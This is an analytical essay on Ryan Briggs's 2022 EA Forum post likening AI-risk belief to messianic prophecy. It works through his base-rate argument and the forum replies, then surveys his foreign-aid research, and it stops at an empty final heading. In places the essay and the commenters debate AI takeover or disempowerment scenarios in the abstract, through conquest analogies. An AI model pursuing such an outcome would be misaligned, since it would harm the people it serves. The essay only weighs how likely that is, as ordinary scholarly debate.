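# Ryan Briggs's "The AI Messiah" and the comparison of AI-risk belief to messianism

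## Ryan Briggs and the argument of "The AI Messiah" (May 2022)

Ryan Briggs, a political scientist who studies foreign aid, posted the short essay *The AI Messiah* on 5 May 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the effective altruism movement's main public discussion site. The essay is about AI-risk belief, the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Briggs claimed that most arguments for spending heavily to prevent this have the same form as a prophecy that God is coming to earth. People have made many claims of that form, he wrote, and all have been wrong so far, so he gave the AI version almost no weight.

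Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. Its members pay for anti-malaria bed nets, campaign against factory farming and try to prevent pandemics. Some also fund or do AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment seems especially urgent to those who accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because losing control of AI would affect every later generation as well as people alive today.

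Briggs was writing about his own movement, effective altruism (EA). He received his doctorate from American University in 2013 and then taught at Virginia Tech, where he wrote the working paper *Does Foreign Aid Target the Poorest?* (2015), which showed that aid in Africa went disproportionately to regions with more of the richest people. His University of Guelph staff page, *Ryan Briggs*, now lists him as an associate professor of political science and development studies. In April 2023, in *Making every dollar count*, an episode of the podcast In Pursuit of Development, he said that he regularly gives money for bed nets and childhood vaccination incentives, and that he came to effective altruism through the philosopher Peter Singer's pond example, which he read early in high school. (Singer compares people in rich countries to someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond and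 could save the child with little sacrifice.) On the EA Forum he posts as ryancbriggs, mostly about human welfare, aid and charity evaluation, and in one comment he wrote that it is wrong to equate longtermism with EA.

### The man who says God is coming

Briggs began the post by saying that he would be direct and did not mean to mock religious people or people who care about AI risk. He wanted to make room for a discussion of the overlap between religion and EA.

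The rest of Briggs's argument depends on a scenario in which a man walks up to you and announces that God is coming to earth. He doesn't know when, but he says it may take only 20 years, or it may take 100, 200 or more. If people are not ready, they will all die, or they could get hell on earth. If they have prepared, they will have heaven on earth, their descendants might spread out over the galaxy, and their civilization could last until the end of time.

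Briggs claimed that most arguments for large investments in alignment research share the form of this speech. He admitted that this might seem glib and asked readers to tell him if he was wrong. He did not compare the speech with an actual AI argument, but it is easy to compare it with the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*. The current version of that essay reports that AI that matches or exceeds people at all tasks is more likely than not this century, and that many forecasters expect it within a decade. It says the change could bring abundance and prosperity for everyone if handled well, but in the worst case could leave people with as little control over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. It adds that preparation is needed and that only a few thousand researchers are doing it. The essay therefore shares the speech's uncertain but possibly near date,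 superior being, two extreme outcomes and need to get ready.

The essay and the speech don't match perfectly. The essay also describes an outcome that the speech doesn't, in which a tiny elite ends up with extreme power. It gives reasons for its claims, starting with what AI systems can already do, while Briggs's man gives no reason for thinking that God is coming.

In logic, an argument's form is the pattern that connects its premises to its conclusion, and two arguments with the same form are either both valid or both invalid. The man's speech has no premises about why God would come, so it cannot share a logical form with an argument that has some. But both make an assertion and call on people to act on it. Replying to a comment under the post, Briggs summarized the shared pattern as the claim that some god-like being will arrive, perhaps soon, and that how people prepare for it decides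 whether they get heaven on earth or die. This is what he meant by a messianic claim, a category he described as narrower than all claims of transformative change and broader than claims about one particular technology.

Scholars of religion use a related term, millenarianism, for belief in an imminent and total transformation of the world, whether religious or secular. The *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* (CDAMM) applies it to Christian hopes for the thousand-year reign of Christ, Buddhist movements awaiting the next Buddha, strands of Marxism, and groups that expected rescue by extraterrestrials. One subtype in the dictionary, "avertive" millennialism, closely resembles Briggs's speech. In this subtype, which the dictionary takes from the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger, believers hold that the right human response can prevent the great catastrophe and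 bring collective salvation.

This category already has secular members, so it can reasonably include a belief about a machine. But scholars built it to describe movements, not to score predictions, and some predictions are hard to score. Buddhist millenarian societies, for example, helped topple the Mongol dynasty in China in the fourteenth century. The next Buddha did not appear, but the political order did fall, so whether the prophecy failed outright depends on how much of it one requires to come true.

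### Almost no weight

Briggs himself put "very close to zero weight on arguments of this form", mainly because of what he called simple base rate reasoning. A base rate is how often a given kind of claim has turned out true, or a given kind of event has happened. The set of past cases counted is the reference class. Briggs's reference class is messianic claims, and by his count their base rate is zero.

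In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells a story that shows why anyone would reason like this. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, each member guessed how much longer the team needed, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The members had taken the inside view, judging their project by its own details. By asking about other teams, Kahneman introduced the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases.

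Briggs took the outside view of AI risk. Kahneman attaches two conditions to this method that bear on the post. One is that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly, which is hard because every case belongs to many classes. The estimated chance that a given plane will crash depends on whether one counts all planes, all planes of that make or all planes of that airline. A forecast about AI likewise belongs to the classes of messianic claims, claims about new technologies and warnings from specialists, which have very different records. Briggs acknowledged that other people pick other reference classes, but he did not argue in the post that his was the right one.

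Kahneman's other condition is that the base rate serves as an anchor, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is known about the particular case. Some arithmetic shows how much can hang on the adjustment. Briggs didn't list or count the failed prophecies, so the numbers here are only illustrative. An old rule of thumb due to the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of a first success after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2). Fifty failed prophecies would leave the next one a chance of about 2 percent, and a thousand would leave it about 0.1 percent. Next, Bayes's rule for revising a probability:

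odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Say a claim starts with a one in a thousand chance of being true. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false would raise that chance to about 9 percent. So a very poor track record is a reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't show that such evidence is missing.

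The record of failed prophecies is also skewed where it concerns universal death. If such a prophecy had ever come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so any living person would find only failures, however dangerous the past had been. This problem doesn't affect prophecies of heaven on earth, since people would be alive to record one that came true.

### Why Briggs would not defer to experts

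One obvious way to adjust the base rate is to ask people who have studied the question, as *Effective altruism in depth* does when it cites expert surveys on when AI will match human abilities. Briggs wrote that he would not update much on surveys of experts or elites from the community making the claim or from adjacent communities. Updating on them seemed "pretty circular" to him, and he thought deferring to such people on past claims of this form would have led people astray.

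The charge of circularity is easiest to see with clergy. Most priests surveyed would say that God exists, but people who think otherwise mostly don't become priests, so the survey measures who joined the priesthood. If people take up alignment research because they already believe that AI is dangerous, a survey of alignment researchers has the same defect. It is less clear whether the charge extends to researchers who build AI systems for a living. They did not enter their field because they worried about extinction, some may well be inclined to dismiss the risk, and Briggs does not say in the post whether he would count them as an adjacent community.

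The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* explains that people in the movement also use "outside view" for a judgment that takes into account what other reasoners have concluded. Briggs relied on the outside view in Kahneman's sense but largely rejected it in this one, at least where the other reasoners are believers or close to them. This combination is slightly unusual but consistent. It makes "take the outside view" too vague a summary of his advice, since someone could read the phrase as a reason to rely on the expert surveys that he set aside.

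Briggs closed this part of the post by acknowledging that others have inside-view arguments they find compelling, and he said he would not dispute the content of those arguments. His goal was to point out a similarity in form that he thought the forum had not discussed much.

### Pledges, tithes and key texts

The final part of the post is more about the effective altruism (EA) movement than about AI. Briggs wrote that he had always found it interesting how EA "recapitulates religious tendencies". He wrote that many members literally pledge their devotion and tithe, and many eat special diets. They attend mass gatherings of believers to discuss the community's ethical concerns, and they have clear elites who produce key texts that members discuss in small groups.

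Most of the items on Briggs's list clearly refer to real features of the movement. Thousands of people have signed a public pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and "tithe" originally meant a tenth. The diets are mostly vegetarian or vegan because of concern about factory farming, and Briggs himself was a vegetarian for a decade. The movement holds conferences and runs an eight-week introductory course in small cohorts. A key text could be *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the case for alignment to a wide public. Briggs used "we" and "us" throughout the list.

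Briggs suggested that, seen this way, it may not be so surprising that "a segment of us wants to prepare for a messiah", since religious communities produce ideas like this fairly often.

### The argument in steps

Briggs did not number his premises. Set out in order, with one step that he left unstated, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Most arguments for large investments in AI alignment make a messianic claim.
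2. People have made many messianic claims, and so far all of them have been wrong.
3. When all past claims of some form have been wrong, a new one deserves very little weight unless there is good independent evidence for it. (Unstated.)
4. The opinion of experts and elites in or near the community that makes the claim is not good independent evidence.
5. So most arguments for large investments in AI alignment deserve very little weight, unless there is good independent evidence of some other sort.

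Most of the disagreement about AI risk concerns the exception introduced by "unless" in the conclusion, which Briggs had said he would not address. His "very close to zero" described his own view. A reader who shares his four premises and knows nothing else about AI should reach a similar view, but one who has studied the technical case and found it strong could accept them all and still think the danger serious.

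These steps don't include the list of religious features, and the argument doesn't depend on it. The post doesn't separate three claims that can be true or false independently: that the case for alignment and the prophecy share a form, that claims of this form are almost always false, and that a community resembling a religion can be expected to produce a messiah.

Only the claim about the track record bears directly on whether AI is dangerous. The resemblance to messianism matters because it puts AI-risk belief in a class of beliefs with a bad record. Without that record, the resemblance would be merely interesting, since many true warnings resemble false ones.

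The claim about religious communities concerns the belief's origin, and a belief with a suspicious origin can still be correct. The claim does have some indirect force. If a movement like EA would have come to expect a god-like being whether or not one was on the way, then its members' belief is about equally likely in either case. The ratio in Bayes's rule is then close to one, so their belief barely changes the odds. This supports Briggs's refusal to count the number of believers inside the community as evidence, the fourth step above, and is probably the best use of the comparison with religion. The comparison can't lower the probability of dangerous AI below the base rate, and it doesn't weaken any evidence that an outsider could check without trusting the believers.

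## The replies on the EA Forum and how Briggs narrowed his claim

Briggs's post drew 44 comments. Some readers denied that AI-risk belief looks much like a prophecy. Others granted the likeness but thought it had little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Briggs, writing as ryancbriggs, answered only a few of them. Across those answers and two later comments, he noticeably narrowed the claim he had made in the post.

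### Which past claims to count

Jackson Wagner asked Briggs what his reference class was. Wagner agreed that religious forecasts of apocalypse had a bad record, but he didn't think worries with a technical basis belonged in the same class. If the class instead included every hard-to-believe warning of a sudden transformation, he argued, some had come true, and he gave three examples.

In 1942 a physicist says atomic weapons are coming, in 10 years or maybe 100, and that humanity might go extinct if it doesn't prepare. In January 2020 a doctor can't say whether a new disease will kill 0.1 percent or 10 percent of patients, but warns that without an immediate lockdown of the province it could spread across the world and kill millions. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztec ruler that strangers have landed on the coast in giant boats, and a few priests wonder if a god has returned. The ruler dismisses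 the matter because he knows how often the priests have been wrong, and the invaders destroy his civilization.

The priests' theory may be a legend from after the conquest, but the example is still good because Wagner's ruler reasons as Briggs does. The ruler discounts a report because it sounds like a kind of claim with a terrible record.

Wagner also suggested that history might contain more sudden European invasions than predictions of religious apocalypse, which would shift the base rate decisively towards expecting transformations. The argument doesn't work as it stands because it compares events with claims. A base rate for warnings has to include the ones that came to nothing, such as alarms about diseases that fizzled out. Wagner chose his cases because the transformations had happened, and he didn't count the failed warnings, just as Briggs hadn't counted the prophecies.

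Briggs thanked him for the pushback and replied with the definition of a messianic claim given earlier. He called this his "natural opening position" on advanced AI. The definition excludes the bomb and the pandemic, since neither is a god-like being. It less clearly excludes the conquistadors, and another commenter found the Aztec case a surprisingly good fit. That commenter couldn't find many cases that matched the prophecy's good outcome. The closest was the Perry Expedition, the American naval mission that pressed Japan to open its ports in the 1850s.

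Wagner answered that he liked the conquest example because small groups with better technology and knowledge had overwhelmed large societies, and an AI might likewise start out vastly outnumbered. He wasn't trying to show that stories about arriving gods come true. He also gave an example in which people could act on what they knew about the newcomers. Māori tribes that got European muskets in the early nineteenth century used them to raid tribes that had none, and the resulting arms race led to as many as 3,000 battles and raids. Some tribes gained, but the Māori as a whole lost heavily. Wagner admitted that this was not an inspiring precedent for an AI arms race.

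He also questioned how many independent messianic claims there have been. Christianity was the obvious source and Judaism another, but he thought most other religions weren't very messianic. He noted that believers in a messiah know what their god wants, whereas people who worry about AI fear a being that we build and whose values may be incomprehensible. He thought that story was closer to one about a sorcerer summoning a demon.

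Wagner underestimated how widespread messianism is. Many Muslims await the Mahdi, a redeemer who will appear before the end of the world, and some Buddhist movements are messianic too. His question about independence is still a good one, because if most of the failed prophecies come from one tradition, they are not independent tests of whether such claims come true.

### What the choice of class settles

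Neither man put numbers on the disagreement, so the following example is invented. Laplace's rule, in its general form, estimates the chance that the next claim is true as

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

One person counts 100 messianic claims, all of which failed, and estimates a probability of 1/102, or about 1 percent. Another uses a wider class of 100 startling warnings, of which 3 came true, and estimates 4/102, or about 4 percent. Both then study the technical case for AI risk and judge that this evidence is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule multiplies each person's odds by ten. Odds of 1 to 101 become 10 to 101, or about 9 percent, and odds of 4 to 98 become 40 to 98, or about 29 percent.

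The table gives the same calculation for other strengths of evidence.

| How much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | 100 claims, none true | 100 claims, 3 true |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 1% | 4% |
| 10 times | 9% | 29% |
| 100 times | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 98% |

Changing the class multiplies the odds by about four in every row. The class sets each person's starting odds, and so how much more likely the evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false to bring them to an even chance (about 100 times for the person with the narrow class, and about 25 times for the other). They have to look at AI, not the class, to find out which row they are in, and someone who thinks the evidence is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true will end up worried with either class.

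The two columns also measure slightly different things. The 1942 warning counts as a success because atomic weapons arrived, although humanity did not go extinct, so the 4 percent is closer to the chance of a great upheaval than to the chance that everyone dies. Someone who picks the wider class because the worry about AI has a technical basis would be counting that fact twice if they then added it as evidence.

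Wagner's point about independence could matter more than the choice between these two classes. If the 100 failures amount to five separate traditions, Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or about 14 percent. But with so few cases, most of that figure comes from the rule itself, which in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Wagner ended by calling this sort of dispute "base-rate tennis". He thought it might reasonably make people a little more skeptical about AI, but that they would learn far more by studying the problem itself.

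### How far to trust a convincing argument

A commenter whom Briggs addressed as Thomas accepted that the base rate was low and explained why he believed the AI arguments anyway. Thomas wrote that most people who meet a complicated argument like this are in a state of "epistemic learned helplessness". They have heard many convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong, or convincing arguments on both sides of a question, so finding another argument convincing is hardly evidence that it is true.

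Thomas thought this attitude was often healthy because it protects people from clever nonsense. Taken too far, it becomes a refusal to trust your own reasoning whenever people with superficially similar beliefs disagree. Someone that modest would have to say they have a one in three chance of being asleep right now, or that Christianity is 31.1 percent likely to be the correct religion, Islam 24.9 percent and Hinduism 15.2 percent, roughly in proportion to how many followers each has.

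Thomas thought EA does share with religious fundamentalism a willingness to take weird ideas seriously, but that working on AI safety was justified because the community had better ways of thinking than most millenarians. Its members check how often their confident predictions come true, think for a long time, and invite others to criticize their conclusions. Thomas expected this process to reach the right answer eventually, or at least to end in an honest "unsure". Thomas also worried that the process might decay as the movement grew, and put the chance of that at probably over 10 percent.

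Briggs replied that Thomas had understood him well and had expressed some of his ideas better than he had. Asked where they still differed, he said that a very large part of the difference was how much to trust the inside view versus the outside view. He placed himself nearer the humble end of the spectrum and added that it was all a matter of degree.

Thomas judged the community's thinking to be better "from the inside" and said in advance that it would be overly modest to ask how it looks from the outside. But members of earlier movements presumably rated their own thinking highly too. If EA's habits do lead to the truth more often than average, there should be evidence that outsiders can check, such as a record of forecasts on resolved questions. A good record would give Briggs a reason to count the community's opinion as evidence, which he had refused to do. Thomas didn't cite one, so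 the exchange narrowed the disagreement to a question of fact without resolving it.

### Arguments and the people who make them

Several commenters thought Briggs should have looked at the arguments about AI rather than the people who believe them. One gave the example of meeting the world's most optimistic man on a sunny day and hearing him remark on the lovely weather. It would be a mistake to doubt the weather because he always says such things, since anyone there can see the sky. The commenter agreed that a source's reliability matters to people who rely on it, as patients rely on a doctor's knowledge, and that Briggs therefore had a point about people who worry about AI only because other EAs do. But the commenter thought the believers' track record hardly mattered to people who had examined the arguments themselves.

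This is largely right, but AI risk in 2022 was harder to judge than the weather, which anyone can check by looking outside. Judging whether a machine far more capable than any in existence would turn against its makers required long arguments with several uncertain steps, and people are bad at noticing errors in such arguments. So even a reader who had gone through all the arguments about AI risk still had some reason to ask how similar arguments had turned out.

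Two readers drew a parallel with climate change. One, Richard, imagined someone dismissing climate scientists because many earlier predictions of disaster had failed. The other rewrote the prophet's speech for an environmentalist: human greed is bringing a terrible disaster, in 200 years or maybe in 20, and if people don't change they could all die, but if they do they can live in harmony. The commenter noted that some environmentalists do talk like this, and that it isn't a good reason to doubt climate science or ignore qualified experts. Briggs could answer that the environmentalist's speech falls outside his class because it has no god-like being. But it has nearly everything else, including the uncertain date and the two extreme outcomes. A reader who wouldn't hold those features against climate science shouldn't hold them against AI, so only the god-like being is left to support the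 comparison.

Briggs replied to Richard that people do have inside-view reasons for believing in the risk, but that he found it "quite remarkable" to think that the god-like figure had failed to show up all those other times and that this time the believers were right. He expected many people to find this reply unsatisfactory.

Briggs did not answer the liveliest objection, which changed the facts of his own scenario. The commenter asked readers to suppose the man shows that praying to the approaching god works, and that anyone who learns the rituals can do it. Companies have made billions of dollars from industrialized prayer, and the prayers get easier and more effective every year. In that case, the commenter argued, people should take the god's arrival very seriously. The commenter concluded that gods are imaginary and AI is real.

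I would rank this reply among the best in the thread if it were qualified, because working prayers support only part of the claim. They are evidence that something powerful exists and is growing, but not that it will become god-like or bring either ruin or paradise. Still, no earlier prophet could offer even that much, and more evidence can keep coming in. A prophecy whose god grows measurably stronger each year should therefore no longer be grouped with prophecies whose god never appeared.

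### Acting on a small chance

Another reader pointed out that you could think Briggs was probably right and still favor work on AI risk. An AI takeover would be so bad, and so few people were trying to prevent it, that the work could have a high expected value (the value of success multiplied by its probability). The same reader distrusted this defense because it felt "sleazy and motivated", though they found it hard to say where it went wrong.

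One possible explanation is that the defense would work equally well for the man who says God is coming. He too warns of an enormous disaster that few people are preparing for. If large enough stakes can make up for any probability, however small, no track record could count against a prophet, and people who reason this way would owe their time to whoever describes the biggest catastrophe. The defense is reasonable only if the probability is above some minimum and there is some reason to think the work would help.

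In the invented example, a person who starts from a hundred failures and finds no good evidence still puts the chance of human extinction at 1 percent, and most people would want somebody to be working on a risk that large. "Very close to zero" would have to mean much less than 1 percent to justify ignoring the problem. Briggs gave no figure, so it's unclear from his post whether he disagreed with this reader.

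One commenter found it hard to imagine someone doing excellent research on a danger they don't believe in, just because clever people disagree with them and the expected value is high. The commenter thought it made more sense to give money or do engineering work for those reasons.

### Deference and devotion

Briggs had supporters in the thread as well. One had asked many EAs who worked on AI risk, or took an interest in it, why they thought it so important. Among the first reasons they gave was some version of "a lot of smart people are very worried about it". The commenter found this understandable, since forming an independent view is extremely hard, but thought it a poor way for so many people to reach a belief. Somebody else suspected that the early converts had weighed the evidence, and that as the idea spread people would adopt it because of conformity, money, recruitment and the authority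 of leaders. A third said the post had put into words a vague concern they had previously only managed to express as "Why are people going around with Will MacAskill's face on their shirts?" (MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism.)

These are anecdotes, but they bear on Briggs's refusal to treat the number of believers as evidence. If a hundred people believe in a danger because ten others do, the evidence is at most what the ten have. One critic replied that deference is normal, since most people believe that the earth orbits the sun because people they respect say so, and nobody calls that religious. This is a fair objection to the word "religious", but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and astronomers can point to successful predictions.

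Other critics thought the list of pledges, diets and gatherings proved little. One noted that every community holds gatherings, and suggested comparing EA with environmental groups and political parties before calling any of its habits religious. Another had the impression that the people keenest on AI alignment were the least interested in tithing and special diets, and that about half of those seen as EA leaders didn't call themselves effective altruists. If that is right, it weakens Briggs's suggestion that a devout community had produced a messiah, because the people most focused on AI would be the least devout members.

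Another comment imagined EA as a Christian charity. Outsiders approve of its work for the poor and the sick, and don't much mind that some of the money goes to theologians and cathedrals. But Christians have a duty to help the poor even if the Second Coming is tomorrow, whereas EAs who wrongly believed that AI was about to arrive might decide that ordinary charity was pointless. A commenter in the same thread also recommended the historian Thomas Moynihan, who distinguishes an apocalypse under God's control from an extinction that only people can prevent.

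### What Briggs kept and what he gave up

In his first replies, Briggs said he had wanted to point out how messianic the claims about AI were, not to talk anyone out of believing that AI might be a large risk. He found this interesting sociologically and thought people who worry about AI might benefit from knowing how they sound to others. He also told Richard that the parallel with religion was not a criticism of EA. Religions are "kind of amazing", he wrote, because they have reproduced themselves and shaped behavior fairly consistently for thousands of years, and EA could learn from them.

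This is a little hard to reconcile with the post, which gave these arguments almost no weight and explained why. A reader who accepted that reasoning would have been less convinced by them. But the post also said its goal was to highlight a similarity, so the replies changed the claim's emphasis but did not reverse it.

The next change came in a discussion of another blogger's post, written shortly after Briggs's and cross-posted to the EA Forum. The post argued that failed predictions of the end of the world shouldn't reassure anyone, because no one would survive to record a correct one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who study threats to human survival, call this the "anthropic shadow". They argue that it leads people to underestimate dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

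A commenter named Toby wasn't persuaded and gave a counterexample. In it, people flip a coin of unknown bias hundreds of times, and if it ever lands heads, they might paint a blue tile red. People whose tiles stay blue will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. But anyone who has written down the results should estimate the bias from them and ignore the tile. Toby thought our own survival was like the blue tile, because once we know which catastrophes happened, the fact that we are here adds no information. The blogger answered that people with red tiles can still look at them, while the dead observe nothing. Toby accepted that the cases differed but couldn't see why the difference should change the answer.

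In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas later took a position close to Toby's. He argued that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. His initial reason for doubting it is that, on standard views of evidence, what people ought to think depends on the evidence they actually have. That evidence includes a long history without extinction, which is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one.

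Briggs sided with the blogger and agreed with the point about survival, though he said anthropic reasoning always left him a bit unsettled because it seemed fundamentally unscientific. If Toby and Teruji Thomas are right, he conceded more than he had to. He then restated his main claim without the base rate. He wrote that the outlines of the AI story match messianic prophecy closely, "just in modern secular clothing", and that this was "at minimum an exceptional coincidence".

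In the same comment, Briggs praised a reading of his post that he credited to Wagner. On this reading, AI may be a real danger, but because much of it is unknown and strange, nobody has a good way to explain it, and people fall back on a story they already know, the Christian one. Wagner had offered this as an alternative that he preferred to what he took Briggs to be saying. In the post, Briggs had treated the resemblance to messianism as a reason to doubt the danger, whereas on Wagner's reading it is a reason to doubt how people describe the danger, and perhaps to pay more attention to less dramatic accounts. Wagner mentioned the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described risks that spread through the whole economy, without a single superhuman machine that suddenly turns on everyone.

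Briggs went further in a later reply under the original post, after his early comments on anthropic reasoning and a survey of development professors. A reader with a Chinese upbringing had returned to the thread to say that the post had never made sense to them because it seemed to assume that something like religion, or even something like Christianity, was nearly universal, an assumption that felt alien to them. Briggs denied assuming that, but said he was "pretty steeped" in the influence of the Abrahamic religions and would now write the post a little differently.

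Mainly, Briggs would try harder to separate two ideas. He was still just as convinced that messianic claims about AI are very likely wrong. But the popularity of such claims might show only that the people making them come from cultures steeped in messianism and use its stories to express their hopes and fears. He did not think anyone should "jump from that to complacency around AI".

Briggs's later comment claims less than the post's conclusion did, at least as most readers would have understood it. In the comment, he is skeptical only of forecasts in which a god-like being brings paradise or ruin, and he allows that AI could be dangerous in some other way. His skepticism therefore doesn't apply to arguments for alignment research that don't involve such a forecast. He never said how many of the arguments he had read were of that sort, or how much he would now spend on the problem.

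Briggs seems to have published nothing on AI risk in 2025 or 2026. As of May 2026, the newest forum comments by ryancbriggs were about foreign aid, charity and human wellbeing.

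## Briggs on evidence, charity and global development, 2017 to 2026

Little of Briggs's work is about AI. Most of his research and many of his forum posts are about foreign aid and charity, and he tends to use data to check what donors, professors and charity evaluators believe. Several times the data have contradicted his own guesses too.

### Where aid goes

In 2017 *International Organization* published the final version of Briggs's working paper on aid in Africa. He used household surveys to map where each fifth of a country's people lived, from richest to poorest, and matched this to the locations of World Bank and African Development Bank projects. Aid went disproportionately to regions with more of the richest people, but not to those with more of the poorest. In 2018 he divided African countries into small map cells and compared the cells' rates of child malnutrition and infant mortality.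 Aid still went to the richer cells after he accounted for population.

Brookings researchers examined 359 World Bank projects in 24 countries, worth nearly $19.3 billion, in *How effective is the World Bank at targeting sub-national poverty in Africa?* They found that the Bank rarely focused on a country's poorest regions, but declined to call this a mistake because it is unclear when targeting poor regions is right. For example, a power line through a rich region might help poor people elsewhere. Briggs answers that most aid projects have local effects, so they have to be near poor people to help them.

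Briggs had a theory that aid goes to richer places because it works better there. A new school, for example, does more good if it has road access and electricity. *Why Does Aid Not Target the Poorest?* (Briggs 2021) tested this and four other explanations with an experiment on the World Bank staff who lead projects. He showed them pairs of invented projects whose features varied at random, such as their size and whether the area was richer or poorer than average. Staff picked the project in each pair that would, for instance, be easier to implement or matter more to the receiving government. Because the features were random, he could tell which of them affected the choices.

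The staff thought aid worked better in poorer areas, the opposite of what Briggs had expected. But they also thought projects there were much harder to carry out, and he told In Pursuit of Development that this was the only one of his five explanations to survive. Some staff later emailed him, unprompted, with stories about terrible journeys and about security rules that kept them from going far outside cities. Staff can't supervise projects they can't visit. Briggs suggested that the Bank could give ease of implementation less weight when rewarding staff.

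The experiment measured what staff believe, so it can't show that poor regions would get more aid if the incentives changed. Still, Briggs registered his plan in advance and reported that his favorite explanation had failed, which is a good reason to take the result seriously.

### What development professors know about charity

In 2022, with a grant from an effective altruism (EA) fund, Briggs emailed about 2,500 professors of international development in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. He suspected that they already agreed with much of EA but had never heard of it. Of the 351 who answered, 87 said they knew enough about EA to discuss it with a friend.

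He asked all the professors to estimate the smallest donation that would save a child's life if it went to one of the most cost-effective charities. His benchmark, from the charity evaluator GiveWell, was about $5,000. The median guess was $72.50 among professors who said they knew about EA and $58.50 among the rest. Only 22 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second came within a factor of ten of the benchmark. He also asked how many times more cost-effective the best charity is than a typical one. He put the answer at about 100, while the median guess was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second.

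Several readers thought the cost question was at fault. One said that people imagine being in the right place at the right time, such as in front of a starving child whose life might be saved by $10 of food and water. Another pointed out that $5,000 is the price of saving lives reliably and at scale and that cheaper opportunities exist, but doubted that the professors had those in mind. Briggs agreed that the question had problems. He had kept it so that he could compare the answers with those other researchers had collected from the public and from experts, and he had worded it to prevent the most common misreadings. He also said that the lowest credible estimate he had seen, for malaria medicine given to children in the rainy season, was $530, which is still about seven times the higher median.

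Another reader suspected that professors are bad with numbers. Briggs doubted it, since economists and political scientists made up about half of the sample and many of them have a lot of statistical training. His own explanation was that professors specialize, and most don't study the cost of saving lives.

Only about 14 percent of the people he emailed took part, and professors who care about charity were probably more likely to reply, which could inflate the figures for agreement with EA. This is less of a problem for the cost question, because that result would change substantially only if the professors who didn't reply were far better informed than those who did.

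Almost 80 percent of the professors agreed that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and should not favor those close to them. Briggs took this as a sign that they already shared EA's basic outlook. I think it shows less than that, because the statement is stricter than his own view. He said on the podcast that he owes more to his children than to strangers. The reason the professors gave most often for their own donations was also a personal connection to the cause or the charity.

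In *Beliefs, Values, and Practices in Development Studies*, Briggs (2024) used a survey of professors and students in the same three countries to examine whether the field lives up to its aim of improving the world, and how its ethical commitments shape research and teaching. For *The Disciplinary Roots of Disagreement in Development Studies*, Briggs and Sumner later surveyed about 300 academics in more than 30 countries, and their results give a reason to doubt that EA would appeal to the whole field. Academics with doctorates in economics and political science tended to favor solving problems within existing systems, while anthropologists wanted to transform the underlying structures. Whether people worked in a rich country made little difference. Buying bed nets clearly solves a problem within an existing system, so an anthropologist could share EA's moral premises and still think its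 charities address the wrong problem.

### Options or happiness

Briggs also thought that EAs could learn from development studies. In an early 2023 forum post, *The capability approach*, he argued for a way of thinking about welfare that he took mainly from the economist Amartya Sen. A "functioning" is anything a person can be or do, such as eating, being a parent or practicing a religion. A "capability" is a real option to have that functioning. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat.

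What matters is which options people can combine. A woman who may either have a child or keep her job has both capabilities, but she can't have the two together. Briggs therefore wanted EAs to expand the sets of options open to people and to give more weight to the sets that people value more. (Sen himself doesn't say that anyone should maximize capabilities. Briggs added that part, and said so after a reader corrected him.)

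He gave the example of two girls who both want to become doctors and do. One has parents who would never have allowed anything else, and the other could have done as she liked. By a theory based only on whether people get what they want, they are equally well off, but Briggs thinks the second girl was much better off.

He argued mainly against the view that we should maximize happiness or life satisfaction. He wrote that American women in the 1970s were happier on average than men, though they lacked many important options that men had. If aid went to whoever reported being less happy, it would have gone to the men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* gives a more general reason for concern, which is that people who live in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope. Their reports of how they feel would then understate how badly off they are.

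A staff member of the Happier Lives Institute (HLI), which ranks charities by how much they improve wellbeing, replied that Briggs was the one being paternalistic. The staff member argued that somebody has to decide which options to provide, and that Briggs seemed to be deciding by intuition, whereas the institute used what people report about their own lives. Briggs answered that money and survival give people many other options, whatever they want to do with them, while anyone who tries to maximize happiness has already decided what other people should want. He added that many religious people would say their own happiness isn't their goal.

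He predicted that American women today would overwhelmingly refuse to go back to the 1970s, and said it would be paternalistic to tell them they were wrong. The staff member wasn't convinced, arguing that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy and that if women's happiness has fallen, we should look for the cause instead of dismissing the data.

They were partly arguing about different questions. The example is a strong argument against using happiness scores to decide who is deprived, but not against using them to notice that something has gone wrong, and Briggs could accept that second use without conceding anything. A harder problem for him, which he admitted, is that there are vast numbers of option sets and people rank them differently. He preferred to track a few obviously important things separately, above all whether people are alive and have money, and to ask the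 people being helped for feedback. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much money is worth a life, and a charity evaluator has to put some figure on that. He also conceded in a later comment that he didn't know how to fit animals into the approach.

The post also contains a thought experiment about a god-like AI. Briggs wrote that if we trained one to maximize happiness, we would all end up on a drug drip, and that he would feel safer with one that maximized people's options. He didn't claim that this solved the alignment problem.

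### Does aid damage governments?

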